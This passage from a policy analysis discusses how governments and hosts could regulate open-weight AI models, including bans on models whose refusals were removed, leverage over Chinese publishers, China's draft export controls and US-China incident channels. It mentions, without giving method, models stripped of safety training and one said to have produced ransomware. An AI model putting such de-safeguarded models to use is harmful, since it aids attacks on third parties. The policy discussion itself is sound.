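Hosts will still have a lot to do. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reports that researchers investigating the site found that the ability to make sexual images of people without their consent was widespread. Hosts can easily classify a derivative trained on pictures of one politician, but a general image model that can make such images as well as millions of harmless ones is much harder to classify. Banning every model that can make them would affect a large part of the field.

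The same distinction applies to language models. A law could ban models made or adapted for breaking into computers. It would probably cover one that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face, which its uploader calls "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its creators say has produced working ransomware. But security firms attack their clients' systems with permission, and they might want that model. The ban would not cover Heron-Free, because its maker adapted it to answer everything.

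A broader law could ban the distribution of any model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Like the earlier idea of treating people who remove refusals as providers, this would help hosts and would need exceptions for researchers. Someone planning a serious crime could still remove a model's refusals at home, and the ban would matter only after an arrest.

### Leverage over Chinese publishers

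A government can tell a foreign company to follow its rules or stop selling in its market. The threat works if the company earns money there. Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba all sell access to models they run themselves, so they have some business to lose.

The threat of blocking a developer's service is weaker when the developer has released its model's weights. An American cloud company that runs Moonshot's Kimi on its own servers may do so without paying Moonshot. If the United States blocked Moonshot's service, Moonshot would lose its American subscribers, but the cloud company's customers could keep using Kimi. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek over personal data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights.

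Rules for local hosts and cloud companies would reach much more of the models' use. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Companies that sell access to those models have offices and bank accounts that American officials can find. Lawfare describes talk in Washington of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that sanctions are "on the table". Either measure could quickly remove Chinese models from American business. But if it applied to every Chinese model regardless of test results, a publisher would gain nothing by making its models safer.

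The American government can already test a published foreign model without its maker's help. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Officials could use such tests to decide which models American companies may host, which would give publishers that want American users a reason to care about the results.

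It is uncertain how much Chinese companies would care about an American market ban, because money from abroad is only part of why they publish weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) also lists attention from investors and engineers, goodwill abroad, and a shortage of chips that makes it hard to serve many users directly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. A ban would leave many of these benefits in place. The EU has a similar problem, since its fines work only if a company has turnover and assets that it can't risk losing.

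### Are Chinese laboratories closing their models?

The Chinese government has more power over these publishers than the US government or the EU does. Webster writes that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He doubts that fear of political dissent will change their minds, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to persuade them.

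There are signs that China's policy on open-weight models is partly changing. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options including a ban on public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the most capable models as a main target. In its October paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interprets the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models.

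The details are gentler than that suggests. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, set out how the ministry would treat different cases:

- Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the controls.
- Companies that release AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, more or less as soon as they applied.
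- Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export and need a licence.
- Selling access to the same model through an app or programming interface would not.

The draft would also prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. It is unclear how either rule would apply to a general model such as Kimi, which can do some of this work despite Moonshot's attempts to limit it. Officials could read the prohibition broadly enough to stop the release of a very capable coding model, or narrowly enough to cover only specialised tools.

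Even with automatic licences, companies would have to tell the government about a release, and officials could later end automatic approval for the strongest models. That would fit the system Cheung and Wang expect, in which companies freely publish basic models, submit leading ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive inside China.

Companies are also making their own choices about release. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept its November flagship closed, unlike earlier ones, though it may simply want to earn more from the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, and DeepSeek's December policy still allows open release for many models. The evidence so far suggests that Chinese companies are closing some of their most capable models and changing little about how they release the rest. If this goes further,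 Chinese controls could prevent the release of dangerous models that no American law on publication would have reached, but China would decide which models count as dangerous.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither step limits what a company may publish.

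MacCarthy thinks it is realistic for the two countries to cooperate on narrow technical dangers, because their police already work together against child abuse image networks and online scam centres. Agreeing on open weights would be harder because China gains more from publishing them. An agreement that restricted only open models would mostly affect Chinese companies, so China would probably want something in return, perhaps concessions on chips.

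The incident channel may be useful sooner. Suppose attackers in several countries start using a copy of a new Chinese model, with its safety training removed, against water companies. American officials can ask Hugging Face to remove the copy, but they have no authority over Chinese download sites. Through the channel, they could ask Beijing to have it removed from those sites, and ask the publisher for test results to help defenders work out what the model can do. Beijing would have reason to help, since the same copy would work just as well against Chinese water companies.
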